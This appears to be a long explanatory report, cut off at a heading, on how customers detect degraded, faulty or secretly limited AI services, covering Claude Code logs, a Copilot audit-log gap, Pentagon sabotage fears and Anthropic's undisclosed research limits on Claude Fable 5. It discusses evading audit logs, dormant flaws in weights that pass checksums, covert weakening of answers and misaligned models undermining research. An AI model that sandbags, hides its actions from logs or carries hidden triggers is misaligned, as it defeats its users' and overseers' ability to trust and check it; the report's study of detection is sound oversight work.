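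Some of the more striking figures are the least reliable. Vanik wrote a script that blocked Claude from stopping whenever it used phrases such as "good stopping point". The script fired 173 times between 8 and 25 March and never before that. But he wrote it in response to the behaviour, adding each phrase after an incident, so it could not have fired earlier. Searching the older logs for the same phrases would have been a fairer test.

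The usage figures are probably missing some of the February records. They show 1,498 requests in February and 119,341 in March, an eighty-fold rise that the analysis attributes partly to wasted work. But the other figures imply about 16,000 tool calls in the first two weeks alone, and 1,498 requests are unlikely to have produced that many.

### What Anthropic disputed and what it confirmed

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on 6 April and posted the same reply on Hacker News. He disputed the analysis's claim that the decline resulted from Anthropic's decision to hide the model's reasoning. Between 5 and 12 March, the share of reasoning blocks in the logs that were hidden had risen from 1.5 to 100 per cent. Cherny said that this change reduced delays and affected only what users saw, not how much the model reasoned. He added that Claude's analysis of the logs may have counted hidden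 reasoning as missing.

The logs support him on this point. Hiding the reasoning made the drop in its length harder to see but didn't cause it. According to Vanik's copy, the typical length of a reasoning block had already fallen from about 2,200 characters to about 720 by late February, before Anthropic hid any reasoning. It was about 560 in the first days of March and about 600 after all the reasoning was hidden.

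Cherny confirmed two changes that could have shortened the reasoning: the lower effort setting and adaptive thinking, which arrived with Opus 4.6 on 9 February and lets the model adjust how long it reasons. He said Anthropic had evaluated both carefully. When asked, he said he knew of no internal change that could have caused the decline, according to vibecodehq. He was probably sincere, but the caching bug had by then been live for 11 days, and his colleagues did not fix it until 10 April.

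Some hours after his first reply, Cherny checked Anthropic's records for five bad sessions whose identifiers a user had sent in. Every request had gone out at high effort, so the new default wasn't to blame. Claude had done no reasoning at all on the turns where it made up facts, including a version number and a list of software packages, and it was correct on the turns where it had reasoned at length. Neither side could have found this alone, since the user knew which answers were false and only Anthropic could see how much reasoning Claude had done for each one. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off for the time being. The user tried it and still got poor results.

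The postmortem of 23 April confirmed that customers' complaints were, as Willison (2026) put it, "grounded in real problems". But its explanation doesn't fit Laurenzo's evidence well. Reading began to fall in mid-February, and the ratio was already down to 2.8 in the week of 16 February and 3.2 in the week of 23 February. Most of the drop therefore came before 4 March, when Anthropic made the earliest of the changes it blamed. The caching bug could have affected only the last week of the logs, and the instruction to write less came after the logs ended.

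Adaptive thinking fits the timing better, but the postmortem doesn't mention it. The analyst wrote in the same Hacker News discussion that the problem had persisted with effort at its maximum and adaptive thinking off. If those settings were in place throughout, neither of the changes that Cherny confirmed explains the decline. The analyst's explanation was that Anthropic was rationing reasoning on subscription plans according to load. The evidence for this is thin because it rests on hourly differences in estimated reasoning, and the most extreme hour has only 13 samples. The change in Vanik's workload may explain part of the fall, but nobody has publicly established what caused the rest.

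### Which measures depended on the vendor

Laurenzo could make her case because Claude Code saves a full transcript of each session on the user's disk. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a commentary written a few days after her complaint, describes these transcripts as a debugging convenience that happened to give customers an audit log. ChatGPT and the programming tool Cursor keep session data on the companies' servers, so their users could not have done the same analysis.

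Of Vanik's measures, the length of the reasoning was the one Anthropic could most easily have taken away. While the reasoning was visible, Vanik could count its characters, although the blogger Patrick McCanna points out that Claude Code stores only a summary of the actual reasoning. After 12 March there was no text left to count, so Vanik used the signature, a string of characters that still accompanied each hidden block. In 7,146 blocks with both text and signature, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971, so the signature's length could be used to estimate the text's. Anthropic could have ended this by making all signatures the same length. Once the text was gone, Vanik also couldn't check whether the relationship still held.

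The counts of reads and edits are more robust. Claude Code has to open and change files on the customer's machine, so the customer could log this with other software even if Anthropic stopped saving transcripts. The user's own words and interruptions are the most robust evidence. They showed that Vanik was getting more frustrated (the share of his messages with signs of frustration rose from 5.8 to 9.8 per cent), but they are little help in explaining why.

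Customers also need to have kept their old logs. Claude Code deletes transcripts after a few weeks unless the user changes a setting, so most customers who became suspicious in April had nothing from January to compare with. Even Vanik had lost most of his logs from January, the month he remembered as the best, and he blamed Claude for the loss.

### Two outside benchmarks, both misleading

Benchmarks should settle such arguments, because they test a model on the same questions at different times. On 12 April BridgeMind, which runs the BridgeBench benchmark, announced that Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", gamers' slang for deliberately weakened. The model's accuracy on a test of made-up facts had fallen from 83.3 to 68.3 per cent, and its rank from second to tenth. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* (Okoth, 2026) reports that the post spread widely, with the claim that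 hallucinations had risen by 98 per cent.

The first score came from six tasks and the second from 30, as the computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out, according to Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized*. The score barely changed on the six tasks common to both runs, so the 24 new tasks may have been harder. BridgeMind also did not say how many times it ran the tasks, as a commenter noted in *Claude Opus 4.6 accuracy on BridgeBench hallucination test drops* (2026), a Hacker News discussion. That number matters because models give different answers to the same question from one run to the next.

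The timing of BridgeMind's post also weakens its claim. The post appeared during the six days when none of Anthropic's three faults was active, and if the benchmark called the model through the API, none of them would have affected its results at any time. The post was a false alarm, but people who already knew from experience that Claude Code had got worse had good reason to believe it.

Marginlab, which runs a daily benchmark of Claude Code, made the opposite error. Its tracker still showed "Nominal" when Laurenzo's complaint was drawing attention, according to *The Claude Code Nerf*. Benchmark tasks usually run without a pause, so they would probably never trigger a bug that appears only after an hour of idleness. Benchmarks also tend to check only whether the final code works. An agent that makes mistakes and then corrects them can pass at the same rate as before while wasting far more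 of a programmer's time.

### The faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic had seen this weakness in its tests before. In August and September 2025, three separate bugs in the systems that run Claude for customers made its answers worse. *The Claude Code Nerf* says they affected roughly 30 per cent of Claude Code users. In a postmortem that September, Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations had missed what users were reporting. Claude is good at recovering from single mistakes, so its final scores looked normal even though people in long sessions met one small failure after another.

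A fault that affects a small share of requests can still affect a large share of users. If 0.7 per cent of requests go wrong at random, a programmer who sends 50 has about a 30 per cent chance of getting at least one bad answer. Most of those who get a bad answer will get only one, which is too little evidence to act on.

The two episodes had different technical causes but followed much the same course. Users complained, Anthropic's tests looked fine, and the company confirmed the faults weeks later. *The Claude Code Nerf* counts five such accusations in eight months and concludes that there was a real bug every time. That count probably leaves out the many complaints that led to no confirmed fault. In November 2024, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why users kept saying that Claude had got dumber. Amodei replied that such complaints are constant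 and that the models mostly don't change. He may well have been right at the time, but a company that constantly hears the same complaint, usually without cause, will be slow to react when it is true.

### Where the seven weeks went

Users noticed the decline within days. They said that Claude Code felt less intelligent soon after the change of 4 March, and Vanik's copy mentions an independent report of worse quality on 8 March. Laurenzo published her numbers after four weeks, and Anthropic published its explanation after seven. Nearly all of the delay came from establishing that the complaints were more than noise and then finding the causes.

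Customers disliked the lower effort setting, so Anthropic restored the higher one on 7 April, more than two weeks before it published its explanation. Taking a model out of service is harder to reverse than changing a setting, so a company would want a much firmer idea of the cause first.

A more serious fault might not have lasted seven weeks. Claude Code was annoying people and wasting their money, but it wasn't endangering anyone, and a hint of sabotage would have brought in far more investigators. In other respects, the conditions were about as good as outsiders can hope for. The users were professional programmers who could check whether their code worked, kept transcripts and could write scripts to analyse them. Anthropic wanted their business, read the sessions they sent in and said it had caused the harm by accident. It also said that customers who sent feedback or posted reproducible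 examples had made the fixes possible.

Laurenzo's measures also detect careless work, through signs such as fewer reads, more interruptions and talk of the "simplest" fix. An agent that meant to plant a flaw in a customer's code could still read every relevant file, follow every convention and finish the job without complaint, and its reads per edit might even go up.

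## What Microsoft Copilot's customers and the Pentagon could record and block

The case against Claude Code rested on transcripts saved on a programmer's disk. Large organisations more often use AI that runs on the vendor's servers, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams that searches a company's emails and documents to answer staff questions. Microsoft writes Copilot's logs and applies the customer's rules, and both the logging and the enforcement have failed. By contrast, Anthropic said it couldn't reach the copies of Claude that the US Defense Department was running, but the department still didn't trust them.

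### What the logs contain

If a customer has auditing switched on, Microsoft automatically logs its use of Copilot. According to Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview*, an entry gives the time, the program, the stored files that Copilot opened and any sensitivity label on those files. Labels are tags such as "Confidential" that an organisation puts on its documents and emails. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* adds that sign-in details can reveal whether someone used Copilot from a device the organisation doesn't manage.

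The conversation itself is in a separate compliance record in the user's mailbox. Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, warns that if such material were in the general audit log, administrators could read their colleagues' private requests, and an intruder who took over an administrator's account could harvest company secrets. Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a third source, an interface through which a customer's own software can fetch the same interactions. An investigator who combines these sources can usually work out what someone asked, what Copilot answered and which files it used. If an agent changes code or sends messages, the customer's code repository and mail server should have their own records of that.

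Microsoft's logging is more limited for other companies' products. Microsoft charges for it by use and keeps the entries for 180 days, so a customer that suspected a slow change over a year would have lost the entries from the first half. Keeping all the logs also carries a legal risk. Office365ITPros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if logs show Copilot opening a file, the other side in a lawsuit may demand to see that file.

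A customer's logs usually lack the model's full reasoning, any instructions the vendor adds on its servers, and other customers' traffic. A log entry may name the model, but the vendor supplies that name, and the customer can't check which weights produced the answer. If an assistant consistently gave one company worse advice than it gave competitors, that company's logs would look normal.

### What customers' guardrails look for

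Most corporate guardrails grew out of data loss prevention, software that stops staff from sending confidential material outside the organisation. Early in 2025 Microsoft began extending such rules to Copilot. According to Office365ITPros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025), blocking the use of files inside a company was a new step, and the first preview had no alerts or incident reports.

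Administrators can choose a label and stop Copilot from using the contents of items with that label in its answers, although Microsoft says the items can still appear in the citations. Other rules can block prompts that contain sensitive information or stop Copilot from searching the web, and the user sees a notice that Microsoft has standardised across its Copilot products. Since August 2026, administrators have also been able to stop Copilot from using emails from outside the organisation, but Asböck (2026) notes in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* that this setting is off by default. A rule for unlabelled sensitive files was still only planned in December, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026). It would cover Cowork, another Microsoft AI product, from about January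 2027.

All of these rules check where material comes from or what kind of material it is. Suppose a purchasing manager asks an assistant to compare three suppliers, and it favours one for reasons unrelated to the manager's needs. Every filter will pass the answer, because it contains no confidential text and the assistant opened only files it was allowed to open. Like other thinly spread misbehaviour, the bias would show only across many such comparisons, unless the manager already knew which supplier was best. Automated code review comes closer to testing whether an output serves the customer, because it examines what a change to a program would do, but it too mostly finds the kinds of fault it was built to find.

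Guardrails can still limit the damage from an assistant that works against its users, because the assistant can't leak a file that a rule stops it from opening. But this protection depends on the rule working, and Microsoft both makes Copilot and runs the software that applies the rule.

### The gap in the audit log

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes used a file's contents without the audit log naming that file. He was trying to produce log entries to test one of his company's own products, as he explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. He found that a user could cause the gap deliberately, and that it could also happen by chance.

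The gap removed the trace of a user's access to files but gave nobody access to new ones, since Copilot can open only what the signed-in user may open. Korman gives the example of an employee who collects documents before leaving to start a competitor. Someone investigating later would have found nothing in the audit log. Microsoft also records files opened through Copilot as Copilot activity rather than as ordinary file access, so the log held no second entry that could have contradicted the first. The text of Copilot's answer may have survived in the employee's mailbox, but an investigator would have needed a reason to look there.

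Korman reported the gap to Microsoft the same day. By 10 July the behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's tracking page still listed the company as trying to reproduce the problem. On 2 August Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. It rated the flaw "important" but declined to give it a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track vulnerabilities, because customers would get the fix automatically. On 14 August it told him it had no plans to inform customers. Korman published his account on 19 August. Office365ITPros tested Copilot that week and found that the audit records named the files correctly.

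Microsoft's reasoning is sensible for the software, which needed no action from customers, but not for the logs, because the fix could not restore entries that Copilot had failed to write. A hospital or bank that used the logs to show who had seen a record needed to know they might be incomplete. Korman's post gave customers this warning after Microsoft had decided not to.

Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had already shown the gap at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, heise online's *AI assistant* reports. Nobody outside Microsoft seems to know when the gap began, so it is unclear how long it went undetected, but about a year passed between Bargury's talk and the full fix. Reading the log alone would not have revealed the missing entries, but any customer could have found the gap during that year by asking Copilot about a known file and then checking the log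 for the entry, as Korman happened to do.

### The confidential emails

The second failure affected the rules customers set for Copilot. Some had told it to leave anything labelled confidential out of its answers, but it still summarised such emails if they were in a user's Sent Items or Drafts folder. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the problem on 21 January 2026. Microsoft issued an advisory 13 days later, on 3 February, blaming a "code issue", and by 10 February it was rolling out a fix. Microsoft did not say whether the fault had always existed or had come in with a recent change, so it is again unknown how long the fault existed before anyone reported it.

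This time Microsoft told customers, through its service notices to administrators. The notice also appeared on a support dashboard for staff of England's National Health Service, according to GMX, which credits the technology site Bleeping Computer with the first press report. The health service said that the emails had stayed with the people who wrote them and that the fault had exposed no patient information. The folders involved hold a user's own messages, which limited the harm but probably also made the fault harder to notice, since few people are alarmed when an assistant summarises an email they wrote.

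Customers could recognise this failure without judging the quality of an answer, because a summary of a labelled email plainly broke a written rule. Even so, an Office365ITPros writer who covers this feature had an affected system and learned of the problem from a reader's comment. The writer then sent a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. The fix had already arrived, so Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the contents. Any customer could run that test every week with a harmless message in each folder. The writer wonders why Microsoft had not tested Sent Items, an obvious place for confidential mail.

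### Whether anyone reads the logs

No good independent figure seems to exist for how many organisations log what their AI agents do, or how many have staff who review the logs. The published percentages come mainly from companies that sell monitoring or security software, which benefit if customers believe that most firms monitor too little. Such surveys also tend not to distinguish clearly between storing logs and reading them.

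Many of Copilot's customers probably store these logs, because it happens automatically. A large firm can't read them all. If 10,000 employees each ask Copilot five questions a day and a reviewer spends one minute on each answer, the firm needs about 100 full-time reviewers. Firms therefore set up automatic alerts for particular events, or search the logs once they suspect something. Korman says in a footnote that ideally something would monitor the logs, but at the very least a company wants the record so that it can prove afterwards what happened. Logs used this way help much more with attribution than with recognition.

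### The Pentagon's fear of a remote switch

According to Amodei's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. Its contract did not allow the Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

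In a 40-page court filing on 17 March, which Frenkel (2026) reported for the *New York Times*, the government argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or "preemptively alter the behavior of its model" if it thought the military was crossing the company's red lines (quoted in Washington Examiner, *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*). This is close to the scenario in which the people who run an AI company turn its product against a customer, though the customer here was the military.

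Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, replied in a filing three days later that the company "has never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working" or to change how it functioned once the military was running it, according to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in April the company told an appeals court that it also could not see how the military used a deployed model, and that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them.

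Two federal courts then reached different results under different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in California set aside one of the government's two designations of Anthropic. She found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. On the question of a kill switch, the majority said that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". It held that building restrictions into a model counts as manipulating it under a 2018 procurement law, whatever the motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Karen Henderson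 dissented because she thought the law covered only deceptive or subversive acts, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

The evidence supports her description. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The customer could see both when they happened, and neither involved a secret change to a model. The ruling is therefore little evidence of whether the department would have noticed such a change. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), but two days later Morse thought the court would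 probably agree to it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### What a fixed copy prevents

Anthropic's claim was largely about a copy already in use, while the appeals court was concerned mainly with the next one.

If a customer runs a fixed copy of a model on machines it controls, the vendor cannot change the copy overnight or switch it off. The flattering ChatGPT update, the altered instructions in Grok and the faults in Claude Code all began with changes that vendors made on their own systems, which would not have reached such a copy unless the customer had installed them. To make sure of this, the customer can disconnect the machines from outside networks and compute a checksum, a short number derived from the weights file that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file.

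Test results for a fixed copy of a model also stay valid as long as the tasks stay the same, whereas a model that the vendor keeps updating may behave differently the next day.

However, a matching checksum shows only that the copy is the one the vendor delivered. If someone trained a hidden flaw into the weights before delivery, the checksum would still match. A dormant flaw could activate without a signal from the vendor, and the pre-deployment testing that Anthropic pointed to would probably miss a trigger that no tester thought of. A customer that has the weights may also be unable to study them, since a vendor can encrypt them so that the machines can run them but staff can't read them.

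The court's point about amber also applies here. A customer has to trust the vendor at delivery, whether or not it later updates. If it updates, it has to trust the vendor's training again and repeat its tests, but if it never does, it will fall behind.

Isolation also leaves fewer people to notice a problem. Anthropic said it couldn't see what the military did with Claude, so its staff couldn't have spotted strange behaviour. People who work on classified networks can't post screenshots for others to compare. Anthropic has also built custom models for national security customers, and the millions of ordinary Claude users would never encounter a flaw that existed only in one of those models.

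## How the hidden limits in Claude Fable 5 came to light

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately weakened the model's answers to a small class of requests and did not tell the users who sent them. The vendors said most of the faults in ChatGPT, Grok, Claude Code and Copilot were accidents, but this one was company policy, and Anthropic described it in the system card. Readers of the card found the passage within an hour, and Anthropic gave up the secrecy within two days. There seems to be no public evidence that anyone discovered the limits from Fable's answers.

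### What the safeguard did

Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a small number of vetted partners get Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, while the general public gets Fable 5. Fable comes with classifiers, programs that look for requests on restricted subjects. If a classifier flags a request about hacking or biology in one of Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app tells the user. If a customer's software calls Fable through the API, it receives a refusal with a reason, unless the customer has arranged for another model to take over.

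Under Anthropic's original safeguards, Fable 5 would still answer requests for help with work on frontier LLMs (the most capable large language models, the kind behind Claude and ChatGPT), but less effectively. Anthropic's examples of such work were building pretraining pipelines (which feed text to a model in the first stage of its training), spreading the training over many machines, and designing the chips. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduces the original passage. In it, Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model.

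Anthropic named three ways of doing this. It could modify the prompt, for example by adding an instruction that the user doesn't see. It could use steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal activity as it runs to push it towards or away from some behaviour. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra weights to change the model's behaviour and leaves the original weights alone. A user might get Fable to repeat a hidden instruction, as users of X did with Grok in February 2025, but the other two methods leave no text to extract.

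Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Critics soon called it sabotage, a word that may suggest more than Anthropic had announced. Limited effectiveness could also mean vague or mediocre answers, and nobody appears to have shown that Fable planted errors in anyone's code.

### From the system card to the reversal

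The first known reader to publicise the passage did so on the programmers' forum Hacker News, in a thread also titled *System Card*. Someone posted the card there at 4:58 p.m. on 9 June, and another user pasted in the paragraph on hidden limits at 5:50. Others in the thread had already summarised the safeguards but missed the exception. At 5:40 one explained that Fable falls back to Opus 4.8 when it detects a restricted task, and a few minutes earlier another had praised Anthropic for this graceful fallback.

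Readers could easily have missed it, because the card is 319 pages long and Anthropic had left this category out of its launch post, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out. They also could not ask Fable to summarise the card. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says Fable would not answer questions about its own card, though Opus 4.8 answered them well.

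The passage then spread through social media and blogs. Jonathon Ready, who runs a small travel app, highlighted it in a post that Willison shared the next day. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate dangers to protect a monopoly. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) also quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who objected that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's research. In his view, this would still advance the frontier but leave power less evenly shared.

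Goldman's 10 June story includes Anthropic's apology and its decision to make the limits visible. The company's account for developers gave the details, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, and API customers would get a reason for each refusal. On 11 June Anthropic replaced the passage in the card and recorded the change in a changelog.

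The reversal ended the secrecy but kept the restriction. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

### Anthropic's reasons for hiding it

Anthropic had one argument for restricting this work and another for doing so invisibly. It worried about helping other developers build models as dangerous as its own, perhaps without comparable safeguards, though it admitted it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls these reasons fully legitimate but acknowledges that the motive may be partly commercial.

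The argument for hiding the filter was that users won't try to get around a filter they haven't noticed. Someone who sees a refusal can reword the request until it passes, so a visible filter has to catch many variations. That makes it slower to build and more likely to stop innocent requests as well. Anthropic could aim a hidden filter more narrowly, and said that this let it release Fable quickly with very few false positives.

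Anthropic acknowledged in its launch post that the visible classifiers were stricter than ideal and sometimes caught benign requests. When it reversed the policy, it warned that users might see more false positives for a while.

But a hidden filter's mistakes do more harm than a visible one's. If a visible filter stops a programmer by mistake, they can complain or use another model, but if a hidden one deliberately weakens an answer, they may spend days working with it. Ready had trained his own ranking system for his travel app, and he argued in *Claude Fable5 is allowed to sabotage your app if you're a competitor* that ordinary companies increasingly do work that only AI laboratories used to do. If Claude gave him bad advice about the system, he could not tell whether the model had made a mistake, his problem had no solution or a hidden limit had taken effect. He overstated the limit's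 reach by applying Anthropic's estimate of 0.03 per cent to developers rather than traffic, but that doesn't affect this point. Users also couldn't check whether the filter made few mistakes, because they couldn't see when it had acted.

Publishing the passage also removed some of the advantage of hiding the limits. Rival laboratories, which Anthropic most wanted to stop, now knew that their answers might be worse than they should be. They could use another company's model or test for the problem, though testing would have been harder than reading a refusal notice. Everyone else had to wonder whether the limits had caused their own bad answers.

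### Why the accounts of the discovery conflict

Press accounts conflict on how the limits came to light. According to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, researchers "noted something odd" when Fable quietly sent certain requests to a lesser model, a practice Anthropic had not disclosed in the documentation. But Goldman traces the backlash to a paragraph in the system card, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* places that paragraph on page 13.

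Anthropic had disclosed the limits in the original card, which mentioned the safeguards in at least three places. In the changelog of the revised version, Anthropic states that a previous version described the initial safeguards and that it has updated section 1.5, which begins on page 13. It also removed a footnote about them from the discussion of alignment risk and changed references to them in a section on the model's welfare. Ready and Willison quote the main passage in the same words as the Hacker News thread, and the copies in the thread and on Willison's blog include the figure of 0.03 per cent.

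Engadget's version also gets the mechanism wrong by describing quiet rerouting. Anthropic had written that Fable would not hand these requests to a different model, so researchers could hardly have caught it doing so. Engadget seems to have confused the hidden limits with the visible fallback that replaced them. The French site Begeek tells the same story in *Anthropic recule sur une limite cachée qui a crispé la recherche*, with the same examples and quotation from Ball, so it is probably not an independent source.

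Neither outlet names a researcher who noticed the problem or shows a weakened answer. The timing also counts against their accounts, because the passage was posted on Hacker News only 52 minutes after the card was. A user may have received a poor answer in that time and wondered about it, but showing that someone detected the limits would take more evidence, such as a set of questions on which Fable did unexpectedly badly. People probably learned of the limits by reading about them.

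Disclosure, in which the developer describes the behaviour, is easy to confuse with detection, in which outsiders work it out from what the product does. In this case Anthropic told readers both that some answers would be worse and why. That is a large part of why this episode took two days, whereas Claude Code customers had waited about seven weeks for an explanation of faults they could see in their own logs.

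### What an affected company would have seen

The exposure formula assumes that affected requests are spread at random, but these were not. If nearly all of them came from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations, and those organisations sent no more requests than average, the safeguard would have affected at least 30 per cent of their requests. An organisation sending ten requests would then have had a 97 per cent chance of receiving at least one affected answer. If those organisations sent ten times as many requests as average, the share would have been about 3 per cent, and an organisation would have needed around 100 requests for a 95 per cent chance. In either case, a working team would have received weakened answers almost at once.

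Recognising them would have been much harder. If the safeguard lowered the share of useful answers from 60 to 50 per cent, a team would need to grade about 385 answers from the limited model and as many from an unlimited one, by the formula applied earlier to the ChatGPT update of October 2026. The team would have had no unlimited model to compare with. Fable 5 was new that day, so nobody had old logs, and few organisations had access to Mythos 5. It may also take weeks to discover that a suggestion about training a large model was bad, and by then the team will have changed many other things.

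A comparison with Opus 4.8 would have helped a little. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a set of software tasks, Fable scored 29.3 per cent and Opus 13.4. If Fable's lead had disappeared whenever the code was for training a language model, that would have been suspicious, though models often improve more at one kind of task than at another. An engineer could have done better by posing the same problem twice, once as part of training a language model and once as part of a weather simulation. Consistently worse answers to the first version would have suggested that the subject was the cause. But few people would run this test unless they already suspected a hidden limit.

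Few companies were affected, which made it harder for them to find one another and compare notes. If, for illustration, 300,000 organisations had used Fable, the safeguard would have affected fewer than 300. Someone who asked 50 organisations at random would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of reaching an affected one. People who train large models tend to know each other, so their chances were better than that. But their employers compete, and to compare notes they would have had to reveal what they were building. Some would also have had to admit to breaking Anthropic's terms of service. If one had complained in public, thousands of other customers could have truthfully replied that Fable was working well for them.

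### If Anthropic had left the passage out

Without the passage, the hidden limits would probably have lasted for months. Unlike the Claude Code faults, they affected few customers, and Anthropic would have had no reason to help anyone find the cause. An employee leak seems the most likely way the secret would have come out, since several teams must have known about it.

Customers might have noticed an early version of the safeguard. Anthropic reports that prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in which the model showed apparent distress. The company tracked this as a possible welfare problem, and with the version it launched, the model showed no more apparent distress than it had without the safeguard. Fixing this was reasonable, but it probably also removed the symptom customers would have noticed most easily.

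Any investigation would have been interrupted anyway. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for all customers, according to Future of Being Human's *A quick update on using Claude Fable 5 for research*. By then outsiders had had about three days with Fable 5, and they had known about the limits for part of that time.

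In the system card, Anthropic also estimates how well outsiders would detect a misaligned Claude, including one that undermined research at other AI developers. Anthropic thinks those developers' staff would be fairly likely to notice steps towards significant harm, because the model's visible reasoning or a clumsy, inexplicable action would reveal them. But it rates this kind of monitoring as only a weak protection. The hidden safeguard also made Claude less useful to other AI developers, though by Anthropic's choice and probably more mildly than a hostile model would. Had it not been disclosed first, the safeguard could have been a rare test of whether customers notice when a model is made less useful to them.

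Anthropic deserves some credit for that disclosure, which drew two days of outrage. Another company might conclude that it should not secretly weaken its product, or that it should not put it in writing when it does. Outsiders would have trouble telling which. The episode is also relevant to the sabotage accusations of November 2026, because by then a company had admitted to secretly weakening some of its model's answers.

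### The problem for outside evaluators

Hidden limits can mislead evaluators even when nobody intends to deceive them. Suppose an evaluator is testing whether a model could speed up AI research, which many people consider one of the most dangerous abilities a model could have. If a hidden limit weakens the model on those tasks, the evaluator will report that it is less capable than it is. The developer would still have the full-strength model for its own use.

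METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5 for this ability. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, some centred on AI research, and concluded that Mythos probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. The hidden limits on Fable are no reason to doubt that result, because METR tested Mythos. But METR reached the model through an API, so it depended on Anthropic to serve the version it had promised. METR noted that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

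Evaluators who had only the public product were worse off. FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very long engineering problems, includes designing new methods for training models. An evaluator who gave Fable such a problem in its first days could not have known whether the model or the safeguard caused a poor result.

When limits are visible, an evaluator can at least count how often they interrupt the model. On Terminal-Bench, another set of programming tasks, Fable scored 84.3 per cent and Mythos 88. Anthropic could report that 20.9 per cent of Fable's attempts had triggered a safety refusal and continued with Opus 4.8, which explains much of the gap. Without a record of those refusals, Fable would simply have looked less capable.

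Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, on 9 November. The introduction to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model and names Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but does not mention limits on AI research. Fable 5.2 may still have such limits, since Anthropic also left them out of its launch post in June. Anyone who measures the new model's ability at AI research should look for limits in the system card and record every refusal, though a refusal count would miss a limit that worked without telling the user.

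## Statistical tests for changes in an AI service

A customer who can't look inside a model can still send it prompts and study the answers. One odd answer means little, because a model picks each word partly at random. But the customer can test the distribution of answers, meaning how likely the service is to give each possible answer to a given prompt. They can check whether this distribution is the same as last month or, if they buy through a reseller, whether it matches the advertised model's.

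In an early attempt to measure such changes, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared ChatGPT's performance on the same tasks at different dates. Critics objected that the study confused changed behaviour with lost ability. For instance, a model that starts putting extra formatting around its code can fail an automatic check even though the code is as good as before. Scores can also stay the same when the model changes. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), Zhu, Ye and colleagues argue that performance alone cannot reveal a covert model substitution, and they compare the answers directly.

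### The rank-based uniformity test

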